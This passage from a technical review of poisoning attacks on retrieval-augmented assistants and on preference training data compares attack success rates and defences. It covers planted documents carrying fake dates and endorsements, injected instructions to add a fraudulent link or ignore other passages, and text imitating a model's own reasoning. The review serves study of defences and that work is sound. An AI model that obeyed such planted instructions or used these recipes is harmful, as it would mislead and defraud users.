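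*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, which also plants one document but doesn't copy the question into it. A language model first extracts what the question asks for, the people and things it names, and how they are related. It then writes a passage that covers all of these and contains the false answer. A second call to the model checks the passage for missing elements and requests revisions, which took 1.3 rounds on average. Finally, the model adds a recent date and an endorsement by a suitable institution.

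The test used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3, with 100 questions per dataset and five retrieved passages. The PoisonedRAG averages are calculated from the rates for each model.

| Average success with one document | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% |
| AuthChain | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |

AuthChain is designed to work on questions that require several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The AuthChain paper argues that earlier attacks handle only simple questions. But PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, did better on HotpotQA, the only one of the three datasets built from multi-step questions, than on the other two. AuthChain is clearly stronger on all three, but these results don't show that multi-step questions gave any protection against earlier attacks.

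The endorsement has a large effect of its own. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, so the planted text had to override a correct answer. They then mixed false documents with correct ones. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer to 2.5 percent of questions if the false documents were plain, and to 46.1 percent if they carried an institution's name and a recent date. A majority of correct documents therefore does not guarantee a correct answer when the model processes them all together, and RobustRAG's guarantee depends on processing them separately.

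The reported success rates of CorruptRAG and AuthChain don't show which attack is stronger, because neither study tested the other's attack. Both studies tested a single PoisonedRAG text against GPT-4o on MS MARCO, with the same retriever and five passages. Zhang and colleagues report a 61 percent success rate for it, and *One Shot Dominance* reports 25 percent. This gap is larger than most of the differences between attacks within either study, and the choice of questions may explain part of it.

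### When the attacker doesn't know the question

All of these attackers write documents for a particular question. In *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker instead wants the assistant to add a link to a fraudulent website whatever the user asks. The attacker also wants the answer itself to be correct, so that the link looks trustworthy.

Each planted text has three parts. The first is an instruction to the model to recommend the link, which makes the text an indirect prompt injection rather than a false claim. The second is a list of words that are common in users' questions. The third is a string of word fragments that a program optimises, one replacement at a time, to make the text more similar to a batch of sample questions. The program sorts the sample questions into 14 subjects and writes texts for each, so that almost any question is similar to at least one planted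 text.

| Dataset and passages kept | A planted text retrieved | Link in GPT-4o-mini's answer | Link in DeepSeek-R1's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 5 | 37.7% | 31.9% | 37.6% |
| Natural Questions, 20 | 56.9% | 31.1% | 56.0% |
| HotpotQA, 5 | 97.6% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| HotpotQA, 20 | 98.4% | 97.2% | 98.0% |

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how varied the questions are. Questions in HotpotQA are more alike than those in Natural Questions, so texts optimised for the sample also match the other HotpotQA questions.

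The attacker did not need to know the question but did need to plant many texts, which made up 0.5 percent of the corpus (about 13,400 texts for Natural Questions and 26,200 for HotpotQA). The sample questions were a fifth of the test set that also supplied the target questions, so the attacker had a good idea of what users ask. The attacker also needed the retriever's weights to optimise the string, without which the planted texts were almost never retrieved. When Shao and colleagues tried texts optimised for one retriever on three of OpenAI's embedding models, a planted text appeared among the top 50 passages for only 3 to 6 percent of questions.

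A secret retriever is an obstacle for POISONCRAFT, but it hardly hinders an attacker who can copy the question. A support assistant is also an easier target than a general search tool, because its customers ask about a narrow range of subjects and an attacker can guess many of their questions.

### Models that reason before answering

Before they answer, many current models write out their reasoning, where they can compare passages and notice contradictions. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps against planted documents. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, with a Qwen model of the same size trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 100 MS MARCO questions, using five retrieved passages per question.

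| Planted text | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence with the false answer | 32% | 24% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 34% | 25% |
| An instruction that also tells the model to ignore other passages | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG passage | 58% | 51% |
| Imitation of the model's own reasoning | 56% | 61% |

All four older attacks weakened, the forceful instruction most of all. The last row shows Song and colleagues' own attack. They first questioned the target system and found that its displayed reasoning tended to go through the passages, pause over a complication, and then draw a conclusion. They then had a language model write a planted document that followed this pattern and ended with the false answer and the marker that closes a reasoning passage. They hypothesize that the target model mistakes the document for reasoning it has already done.

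The drop from 65 to 32 percent is too large to attribute to chance. The rise from 56 to 61 percent is only five questions in a hundred and could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the new attack did not weaken. The new attack's documents were retrieved for 89 percent of questions, compared with 99 percent for PoisonedRAG's. In a further test with reasoning models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all the attacks became less effective as model size increased.

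POISONCRAFT's results suggest the opposite. With 20 passages from Natural Questions, DeepSeek-R1 added the link in nearly every case where a planted text had been retrieved, while GPT-4o-mini did so in just over half. The attacks' different goals may explain the difference. Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a false answer contradicts other passages, but a recommended link contradicts nothing, so a model that works carefully through its passages may follow the instruction to include it. The studies also used different models, and neither tested this explanation.

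### Refusals and poisoned memories

Planted documents can also stop an assistant from answering. Xu and colleagues list two attacks of this type, Blocker and MutedRAG. The planted text must still be retrieved, but it doesn't have to make a particular falsehood believable. Developers often tell a RAG system to admit that it doesn't know when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, so an attacker can succeed by making the answer absent from those passages or making it seem absent.

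PoisonedRAG's weakest variant shows how little this might take. Five copies of the question, with no false passage attached, filled all five places in the ranking, so the model received no honest passages. It gave the attacker's answer only 3 percent of the time on Natural Questions, but Zou and colleagues counted only the false answers the attacker had chosen. The 3 percent therefore leaves out any questions the model could no longer answer. To the support company, such a refusal would look like an ordinary gap in the wiki.

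Some assistants also have a long-term memory of past exchanges, which they search when a new request comes in. This memory is in effect a retrieval corpus that the assistant writes. Xu and colleagues describe three attacks, AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft, that plant records in the memory of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The records affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does.

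An agent retrieves AgentPoison's planted records when a request contains a trigger. Shao and colleagues object that the attacker must get the trigger into someone else's request, which is rarely possible. MINJA assumes much less, since its attacker only sends queries, as any user can, and relies on the agent to save the resulting exchanges.

The risk to other people depends on how the developer has divided the memory. If the support assistant keeps one memory for all customers and an attacker gets it to accept a year-long refund period, it could retrieve that conversation when the next customer asks about refunds. The wiki's edit history would not reveal the attack, because the attacker never edited the wiki. If each customer has a separate memory, the false refund period would mostly affect the attacker's own conversations.

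### What the laboratory grants the attacker

In these experiments, the researchers add the planted text to the corpus themselves and no editor reviews it, so it always gets in. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5 percent of Wikipedia documents. *One Shot Dominance* acknowledges that its attack has not been tested on corpora with strict checks on content or access, which a careful company would want to have.

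Most of the attacks also assume that the attacker knows the question. Xu and colleagues classify 33 of the 64 attack studies in their survey as assuming a fixed target known in advance. The attacks can still succeed when the question is worded differently. When a language model rephrased the questions, AuthChain's success rates changed by at most six points, and PoisonedRAG's fell from 97 to 87 percent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 percent on MS MARCO.

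Conversation before the target question has a larger effect. With GPT-3.5, three rounds of related dialogue cut AuthChain's success rate from 90 to 61 percent on HotpotQA, and from 74 to between 54 and 57 percent on the other two datasets. The success rate of PoisonedRAG with a single text fell to between 16 and 27 percent. The researchers suspect that the earlier dialogue supplied evidence for the correct answer. Customers of a support assistant often reach their real question only after a few exchanges, so tests that use single questions probably overstate the risk to them.

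The retriever in these experiments usually keeps five passages and ranks them by vector similarity alone. Keeping more passages (up to 30) weakens PoisonedRAG but not CorruptRAG. Many products also match keywords, which can push optimised strings down the ranking but is less effective against text that repeats the user's words.

The questions have short factual answers so that a program can check replies for the attacker's answer. This check can count a reply as a success even if the reply mentions the false answer only to reject it. Zou and colleagues compared the program's results with their own reading of the replies and found similar success rates, with differences of up to eight percentage points. In PoisonedRAG's default setup, the model answered only 70 percent of the Natural Questions correctly from clean passages, so some of the attacker's successes replaced one wrong answer with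 another. None of these studies measured success on open questions, such as which of two products to buy, where a planted text might shift the emphasis without stating anything false.

### The subject matter of the corpus

The standard datasets draw on Wikipedia and the general web, but companies usually connect an assistant to specialised documents. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, March 2026) compared 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security, with 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. All the attacks concerned security. One example was getting an assistant to recommend switching off a login check.

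Thornton's attack uses two documents. One is mostly legitimate and links ordinary security topics to the attack's subject, while the other contains the harmful advice. The attack counted as a success only if both documents appeared among the top ten results for the target question and stayed hidden otherwise, appearing for fewer than 30 percent of harmless questions.

| Corpus | Both documents retrieved | Stayed hidden | Both conditions met |
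|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Wikipedia | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The result for Wikipedia was zero only because the planted documents also turned up for harmless questions. They reached the model every time. Few Wikipedia articles discuss login checks, so a planted document about them is the nearest match for almost any question that touches on security. On the security site, hundreds of legitimate posts match the same questions, which makes the planted documents harder to retrieve but also harder to notice. A repeat with 25 attacks on Wikipedia gave the same pattern, but it used a sample of only 2,000 articles, so the planted documents had even less competition.

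Detection depended on the corpus in a similar way. A filter that looks for unusual vocabulary had an F1 score of 0.40 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on the security site. F1 combines the share of planted documents found with the share of flagged documents that were planted, and a perfect filter scores 1. Words like "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but not among security posts. Another method, which compares how often a document is retrieved for sensitive questions and for harmless ones, scored higher on both, at 0.63 and 0.17, and lost a smaller share of its score on the security site.

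Thornton describes the detection results as exploratory, and they rest on only nine attacks per corpus. Because every attack was about security, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the type of corpus from the effect of the match between corpus and attack. A false claim about a medieval battle might go undetected in Wikipedia. The match is what matters for the support company, because a planted page about refunds would use the same words as the many refund pages already in its wiki, and a filter trained to spot odd vocabulary in an encyclopedia could easily miss it.

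The attack's success also depended on the language model. Thornton put both planted documents into the prompt with five harmless ones and tried 15 scenarios on each of five models. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4, as measured by an automatic comparison of the answers with the harmful advice. A language model acting as judge found unsafe content in only one of Claude's 15 answers, so several of the nine answers counted as successes probably mentioned the planted advice without recommending it.

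A final test used 156,777 documents from a network security company. Planted documents written for other corpora were not retrieved in any of three scenarios. After Thornton optimised them with the embedding model that the company's search used, they ranked first or second in all three.

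## Tests of defences for preference data

A company that wants to keep training on votes can use a loss that tolerates wrong labels, assess how reliable the voters are, or search the data for records that make the model worse. Many of these methods were first developed to handle careless raters, whose mistakes are more or less random. Tests against an attacker who chooses which labels to falsify are more recent and less common.

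### Losses that allow for wrong labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) presents rDPO, for which the developer assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, less than half, is wrong. If $\ell(y_w\succ y_l)$ is the DPO loss for a recorded vote and $\ell(y_l\succ y_w)$ the loss for the opposite vote, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w\succ y_l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_l\succ y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

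If labels flip at random at exactly the rate $\varepsilon$, the correction cancels the errors on average. Suppose 90 customers vote for the true answer about refunds and 10 vote for the false one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the correction changes these counts to 100 and 0, which is right if the ten votes for the false answer were mistakes.

Suppose an attacker has cast six false votes against five honest ones. The correction changes the counts to about 6.1 and 4.9, which raises the false answer's share from 54.5 to 55.7 percent. The correction enlarges any majority, including that of an attacker who has outvoted honest customers on a question that few of them vote on.

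Dr.DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), takes one extra line of code. It weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's current loss and $\tau$ is a constant. At $\tau=1$, a vote to which the model assigns a 90 percent probability counts nine times as much as one to which it assigns 10 percent. All pairs have equal weight when training starts, so a false vote loses weight only after the model has learned from honest votes to assign it a low probability. On a subject with no honest votes, a false vote would gain weight as the model learned to predict it.

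Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, guard against three differences between training and use: in the mix of user groups, the wording of prompts, and the preferences themselves. The part that deals with wrong labels adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(M)+\rho\,\max(M,0),\qquad M=\beta m_\theta$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest probability of a wrong label that the developer wants to guard against. Plain DPO can always lower the loss on an uncontradicted vote by widening the margin $M$. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at $M=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 2.2 for $\rho=0.1$. This limits the effect of both honest and false votes, but only loosely. At $\beta=0.1$, the model's odds of giving the preferred answer over the other could still grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, before reaching that limit.

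### Flipping 10 to 40 percent of the labels

Jian and Yang compared the three losses with plain DPO on an artificial task. A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters wrote eight continuations for the opening words of a short text. The researchers scored the continuations with a formula that weighted fear at 80 percent and anger at 20 percent, and used the best and worst as winner and loser. They then flipped between 10 and 40 percent of the training labels, either at random or by choosing the pairs with the widest score gaps, and measured how many unaltered test pairs each model ranked correctly.

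Every method became less accurate as the share of flipped pairs grew. rDPO did best when the flips were random, while TPO generally beat DPO and performed about as well as Dr.DPO. When the flips targeted the pairs with the widest gaps, Dr.DPO did well if few pairs were flipped, and TPO did best if many were.

The settings may have put rDPO at a disadvantage at high shares, because Jian and Yang tried values of $\varepsilon$ only up to 0.2. They also tuned every method on clean validation labels, which a company with a poisoned dataset may not have. For this test they switched off the other two parts of TPO. One of these gives more weight to groups of records that the model fits badly, to protect small groups of users, and a batch of false votes could look like such a group.

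Tolerance of flipped labels can also reduce accuracy when the data has not been poisoned. In a separate experiment with unflipped labels, the same model ranked 88.8 percent of test pairs correctly after DPO, 84.2 percent after Dr.DPO and 90.6 percent after the full version of TPO.

Neither way of flipping labels was designed with the defence in mind. The measure is also too coarse to detect a narrow attack, since a model could rank 85 percent of all pairs correctly and still get every pair about refunds wrong.

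### Deleting the most influential pairs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove a limit that holds even if the attacker knows the defence. In the log-linear model they had used to design attacks, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a length $s_i$ that depends on the two answers but not on which of them won. A developer can therefore rank the pairs by $s_i$ without knowing which labels are false. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest $s_i$, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects.

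With $N$ pairs in all, and $s_{(j)}$ the $j$-th highest score, the gradient on the remaining data differs from the gradient on the full honest data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the honest information lost by deletion, and the second covers flips among the pairs that remain. Without deletion, $K$ flips can shift the gradient of plain DPO by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the first term. The guarantee for Trim-K is therefore never stronger than the one for plain DPO. Trim-K can still do better in practice, because deleting honest pairs may shift the gradient much less than the formula allows. The researchers say that the theorem doesn't rank methods.

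They tested it on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with text features from a small frozen language model. The attacks flipped 30 percent of the labels, or 48,000, which the researchers call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The table gives each model's KL divergence from one trained with DPO on honest labels, measured over sets of 100 candidate answers, where lower is better.

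| Attack | No deletion | Trim-K | Soft version, which reduces weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the pairs with the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Greedy attack toward chosen weights | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first attack flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes, so the 0.018 comes only from training on less data. The second used the greedy method from Yang and colleagues' earlier paper, and all three models in that row had an added penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Deletion improved the result by only 9 percent against this attack. An attacker who knew about Trim-K could run the greedy method on the pairs that survive deletion, but the experiment did not test this. Yang and colleagues note that when the attacker flips fewer labels, the lost data and the added penalty can do more harm than the attack.

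The guarantee is also weak for rare subjects. The proof bounds the change in the weights by dividing the gradient error by the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. A subject with few votes contributes little curvature, so the bound can be loosest for the subjects where an attacker needs the fewest votes.

### Judging the voter instead of the vote

Someone who casts many false votes may leave a pattern, even though each vote alone may look like an honest disagreement. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this idea at Meta AI in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe chat messages, using about 200 examples that users had labelled safe or unsafe, roughly ten per user. In the tests with trolls, half of the simulated users were malicious.

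The researchers checked each label against the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data. They could then remove the labels that differed from the prediction, remove every label from users whose labels differed too often, or do both. A softer method scored each label by a weighted average of its own plausibility and the plausibility of the same user's other labels.

| Error rate of the final classifier | Honest users only | Trolls who flip 80% of labels | Trolls who mark subtly unsafe messages as safe |
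|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Weighted score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing suspect users alone did worse than removing suspect labels, because it also discarded the correct labels from part-time trolls. Combining the two methods worked best against ordinary trolls, though only 54 percent of the examples removed had been mislabelled by trolls.

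The trolls in the last column acted more like someone planting a falsehood. They supplied only unsafe messages without obvious bad words, and always marked them safe. Every filter in the table made the classifier worse than using no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data held no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Two hundred consistent votes about an invented animal would present the same difficulty, since a model trained on some of them would predict the others. Checking each user's votes with a model trained on none of them might help, though an attacker could get around this by opening more accounts.

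Ju and colleagues also tested the weighted score on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. The score identified poor messages more accurately than one based on each message alone. The test covered the messages people wrote rather than their votes. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports large gains from filtering by user when trolls are present, and little loss when they are not.

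### Learning how far to trust each rater

Other researchers estimate a rater's reliability during training. Yamagata (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, did so for a group of human trainers and reported accurate estimates even when some of them were adversarial. In January 2026, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) went further by giving each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ that can be negative:

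$$P_k(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[\,r(y_1)-r(y_2)\,]\big)$$

Training raises $\alpha_k$ for raters who agree with the learned reward $r$ and moves it toward zero for those who seem to vote at random. It becomes negative for raters who consistently vote the wrong way, so their votes still supply information once reversed. But changing the sign of $r$ and of every $\alpha_k$ leaves all the probabilities the same, so the votes alone don't determine which side is honest. The method therefore needs reliable raters to outnumber adversarial ones. It learns from comparisons of action sequences in reinforcement learning, and would need testing on a chatbot's answers.

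A customer who knew that the company scored its voters could vote honestly on everything except refunds. If this customer cast 90 honest votes and 10 false ones, they would be wrong 10 percent of the time, while OpenAI's honest contractors disagreed with one another about 27 percent of the time. A company that used a single trust value for each customer would therefore trust the ten false votes. Separate values for each subject would prevent this, but the company would have few votes from which to estimate them on rare subjects. An attacker with many accounts could also cast a single vote from each.

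Incentive-compatible collection is designed to make honest rating the most profitable choice, for example by paying raters more when they agree with others who saw the same answers. This could discourage a contractor from clicking at random to save time. It protects less against someone who gains more from the false refund claim than from the payment, and a company that doesn't pay for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings has no payment to withhold. Agreement is also a poor sign of honesty when the attacker controls most of the accounts voting on a question.

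### Tracing harm back to a label

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training record counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to reward models. The auditor first assembles a small validation set of trusted comparisons. For each training record $d$, the influence on the validation loss is

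$$I(d)=-\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d)$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the loss on that record and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the record more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

Min and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one experiment they flipped about 980 labels to favour longer answers, and in another about 630 to favour answers that flatter or agree with the user. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 80 percent of the time in the length experiment and 71 percent in the flattery experiment. Guessing would give 50 percent, and several standard outlier detection methods reached about 60. At the same false alarm rate, the method also found more flipped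 labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the pairs directly.

They then looked for existing errors in the original dataset. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The reviewers judged 38 of the suspect labels to be correct, so deleting all 100 would also remove good data.

The audit is practical for a dataset of moderate size. Processing 100,000 records took 11.1 hours, compared with 28.8 for an earlier method, and the final influence calculation took 92 seconds. Most of the time saved came from compressing each record's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. A company that holds back new votes before training on them would have time to run the audit. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also found influence functions promising for reward models, on one small dataset. A substitute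 that compares gradients and needs less computation was better at finding helpful records but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

The flips in Min and colleagues' tests followed a consistent bias, so they resemble deliberate poisoning more than random errors would. But the researchers knew which bias to look for, and they chose validation comparisons to expose it, ones in which the concise or unflattering response won. Accuracy dropped when the comparisons came from a different dataset. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, so the software company could write 50 about refunds and search for votes that push the model the other way. It would be unlikely to write any about a subject that only the attacker had in mind.

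Repetition may also hide false votes from this method. Once a reward model has fully learned a preference, the gradient $\nabla\ell(d)$ of each record that expresses it is close to zero, and so is the record's influence. If 200 votes support the same false claim and nothing contradicts them, removing any one would change little. Min and colleagues did not test the method on a subject poisoned this way, or against an attacker who tries to evade the audit.

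### No test against the ordinary-user attack

None of these studies tested its defence against the ordinary-user attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. That attack was strongest under KTO, which uses single votes, while rDPO, Dr.DPO, TPO and Trim-K all require pairs. User scores and influence functions could work with single votes, but the attack's training records came from a program rather than from accounts with a voting history. A useful test would spread the 200 poisoned votes over several accounts that also vote honestly, add some honest votes on the same subject, and let the attacker adjust the prompts after learning how the filter works.

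## Tests of defences for retrieval

If a planted page gets past any checks the software company makes before indexing, the company can still act when a customer asks a question. It can delete suspicious passages before they reach the model, change how the model weighs retrieved passages, or change the ranking. Researchers designed most of these defences against PoisonedRAG, an attack whose texts combine a copy of the user's question with a short passage containing the false claim.

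### Filtering passages by their wording

A perplexity filter looks for text that reads badly. A small language model goes through a passage $R$ and measures how unexpected each word $r_i$ is, given the words before it:

$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i}\log p(r_i\mid r_{<i})$$

Strings that a program has optimised for the ranking tend to have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter can catch them. A false passage written by a language model reads smoothly and usually gets through.

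In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the fluency of each passage's two halves separately, since planted texts often consist of two ill-matched parts. Their system removes a passage if the halves differ greatly in fluency, if either half has unusually low fluency, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. It retrieves 15 passages instead of five so that enough remain after filtering. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it missed 3.8 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 2.8 percent of the legitimate ones. Scoring whole passages missed 41 percent and wrongly flagged 70 percent.

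The system is called RAGuard. Kumar and colleagues published an unrelated system with the same name in July 2026. Below, "2025 RAGuard" refers to the first system and "2026 RAGuard" to the second.

Some details of the 2025 RAGuard results are puzzling. According to the published description, the similarity threshold is the 97.5th percentile among 1,000 random passages. Almost any passage that a retriever ranks in its top 15 out of 2.7 million would exceed that, poisoned or not, so the threshold in the experiments was presumably set another way. GPT-3.5 also answered 99.9 percent of the questions correctly under attack. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the same model and drew on the same set of 100 questions, but measured only 83 percent accuracy with no poison. More lenient scoring or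 a different set-up may partly explain RAGuard's higher figure.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on accuracy, but it offers little assurance. If $x$ is the probability that a retrieved text is poisoned and survives all the filters, the bound for $k$ passages is $1-e^{-ck}$ with $c=\frac13(\frac12-x)^2x$. For five passages this is at most about 3 percent. The proof also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever most of its passages are honest, but the experiments with dated, institution-endorsed falsehoods contradict this.

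Edemacu and colleagues measure something other than fluency. Their method, FilterRAG, has a smaller language model answer the question from one passage $d$ at a time. It then counts how often words related to the question $q$ or to that answer $a$ occur in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in it:

$$\text{Freq-Density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus a)\cap d}\mathrm{Freq}(w,d)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

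A short page that repeats the question about refunds and then answers it has a high density. FilterRAG deletes passages whose density is above a threshold. The table shows the results for GPT-4 on MS MARCO as the threshold rose.

| Threshold | Poisoned share of the passages kept | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
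| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |

Without any poison, the system answered 85.1 percent correctly and matched the attacker's answer 5 percent of the time. A threshold of 0.2 therefore works well here, but the researchers could see which value was best because they knew which passages were poisoned. The strictest threshold removed almost all the poison, but it also removed so many unpoisoned passages that accuracy fell by more than 20 points. A company's FAQ entries would be at particular risk of removal because, like the poisoned passages, they repeat a question and answer it in a sentence or two.

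A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the single threshold with a classifier trained on density, perplexity and two related measures. It usually kept more correct answers. But its training examples included poisoned texts that GPT-4o wrote to imitate those in the test, and a company would have no such samples of an attack it hadn't seen.

The set-up also favoured both versions. Every question came with two poisoned and two honest passages, and the model was to receive two of the four. Real retrieval might return five poisoned passages or none. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG and acknowledge that other attacks might behave differently.

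### Comparing passages with one another

Planted texts about the same question tend to resemble each other, so *TrustRAG* (2025) clusters the retrieved passages with K-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around shared averages, and removes clusters that look suspicious. The model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining passages, resolves any conflicts and assesses its own conclusion.

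A single planted page has no near-copies to cluster with. When one passage in five was poisoned, removing the conflict-resolution step made the system much more vulnerable, and the *TrustRAG* paper calls that step the most critical part of the defence. The step may help the support assistant less. A model may know from training who directed a film, but it probably doesn't know how long this company gives refunds, so it has little to check a false page against.

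Clustering can also remove legitimate passages, because they resemble each other too. Cheng and colleagues, testing a rival system, found that TrustRAG flagged 20 percent of legitimate passages on Natural Questions and 47 percent on MS MARCO when there was no attack. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, it flagged at least 92 percent of the planted texts on the three datasets, but also 55 to 69 percent of the legitimate ones.

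*SeCon-RAG* (2025) tries to limit the loss of honest passages by deleting a passage only if a clustering filter and a filter based on meaning both flag it. An attacker therefore has to get past only one of them. RAGuard (2025) deletes a passage if it fails any test, so an attacker must pass them all, but each added test may also delete honest passages.

ReliabilityRAG checks retrieved passages for contradictions instead of similarities. According to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language-inference model marks which pairs of passages disagree, and a program selects the largest set without disagreements. The system then builds its answer from keywords in that set. By this description, it would exclude one false refund page if two accurate pages stated the 30-day limit, but five matching false pages could form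 the largest consistent set.

### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

In most papers on defences, researchers test a few attacks that they chose themselves. In a 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks against 7 defences on 15 datasets, with 100 target questions for each type of attack. Five of the datasets were standard collections, and the other ten were enlarged versions with extra passages containing the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from five retrieved passages and also judged the answers.

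The defences included TrustRAG and three other systems. RobustRAG answers from each passage separately. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support an answer. AstuteRAG has the model write a passage from memory and compare it with the retrieved ones. The remaining defences were a perplexity filter, a filter on the length of each passage's vector, and paraphrasing, which rewords the user's question before the search. The table shows six of the attacks on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the percentage of correct answers.

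| Attack | No defence | Perplexity | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | 62 / 27 | 60 / 27 | 57 / 39 | 58 / 39 | 31 / 43 | 5 / 68 |
| CorruptRAG, smoothed version | 88 / 4 | 89 / 4 | 62 / 37 | 69 / 23 | 26 / 46 | 4 / 70 |
| Instruction to give a false answer | 94 / 2 | 94 / 3 | 41 / 54 | 42 / 42 | 28 / 39 | 3 / 72 |
| Instruction to refuse | 85 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 7 / 79 | 8 / 78 | 53 / 42 | 1 / 75 |
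| Text written to cause a refusal | 87 / 13 | 88 / 12 | 0 / 78 | 1 / 73 | 11 / 78 | 1 / 74 |
| AgentPoison, refusal after a trigger | 99 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 4 / 71 | 8 / 67 | 49 / 40 | 2 / 67 |

TrustRAG did best, with no attack succeeding on more than 6 percent of the questions from Natural Questions. The perplexity and vector-length filters had almost no effect. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped most attacks that aim for a refusal, but attacks using false claims still succeeded against them more than half the time. RobustRAG cut false answers by at least half but remained vulnerable to instructions to refuse. Its robustness certificate did not apply because the proof allows only a small minority of the retrieved texts to be poisoned, and PoisonedRAG's texts took more than nine-tenths of the retrieved places, judging from the retrieval scores.

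Defences can make a system less accurate, even when the attack would have failed without them. Phantom, which aims to cause refusals when a trigger appears in the question, had a success rate of zero with no defence, and the system answered 99 percent of its questions correctly. TrustRAG lowered accuracy to 82 percent. Paraphrasing lowered it to 69 percent and raised Phantom's success rate to 30 percent.

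Enlarging the datasets reduced the attacks' success without any filter. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62 percent to 11 percent in the medium version and 3 percent in the large one. CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated, fell more slowly, from 88 percent to 50 and then 20 percent, and it still reached 44 percent on the largest version of MS MARCO. The software company could apply the same approach by stating its refund period on every relevant page, but a clustering filter may delete legitimate pages that have similar wording.

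### Four answers to each question

Phantom's result raises the more general problem that a lower attack success rate can hide new failures that a defence causes on other questions. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, looked for such failures by collecting four answers to every question while keeping the attacker's target, the model and its settings the same.

| Retrieved passages | Without the defence | With the defence |
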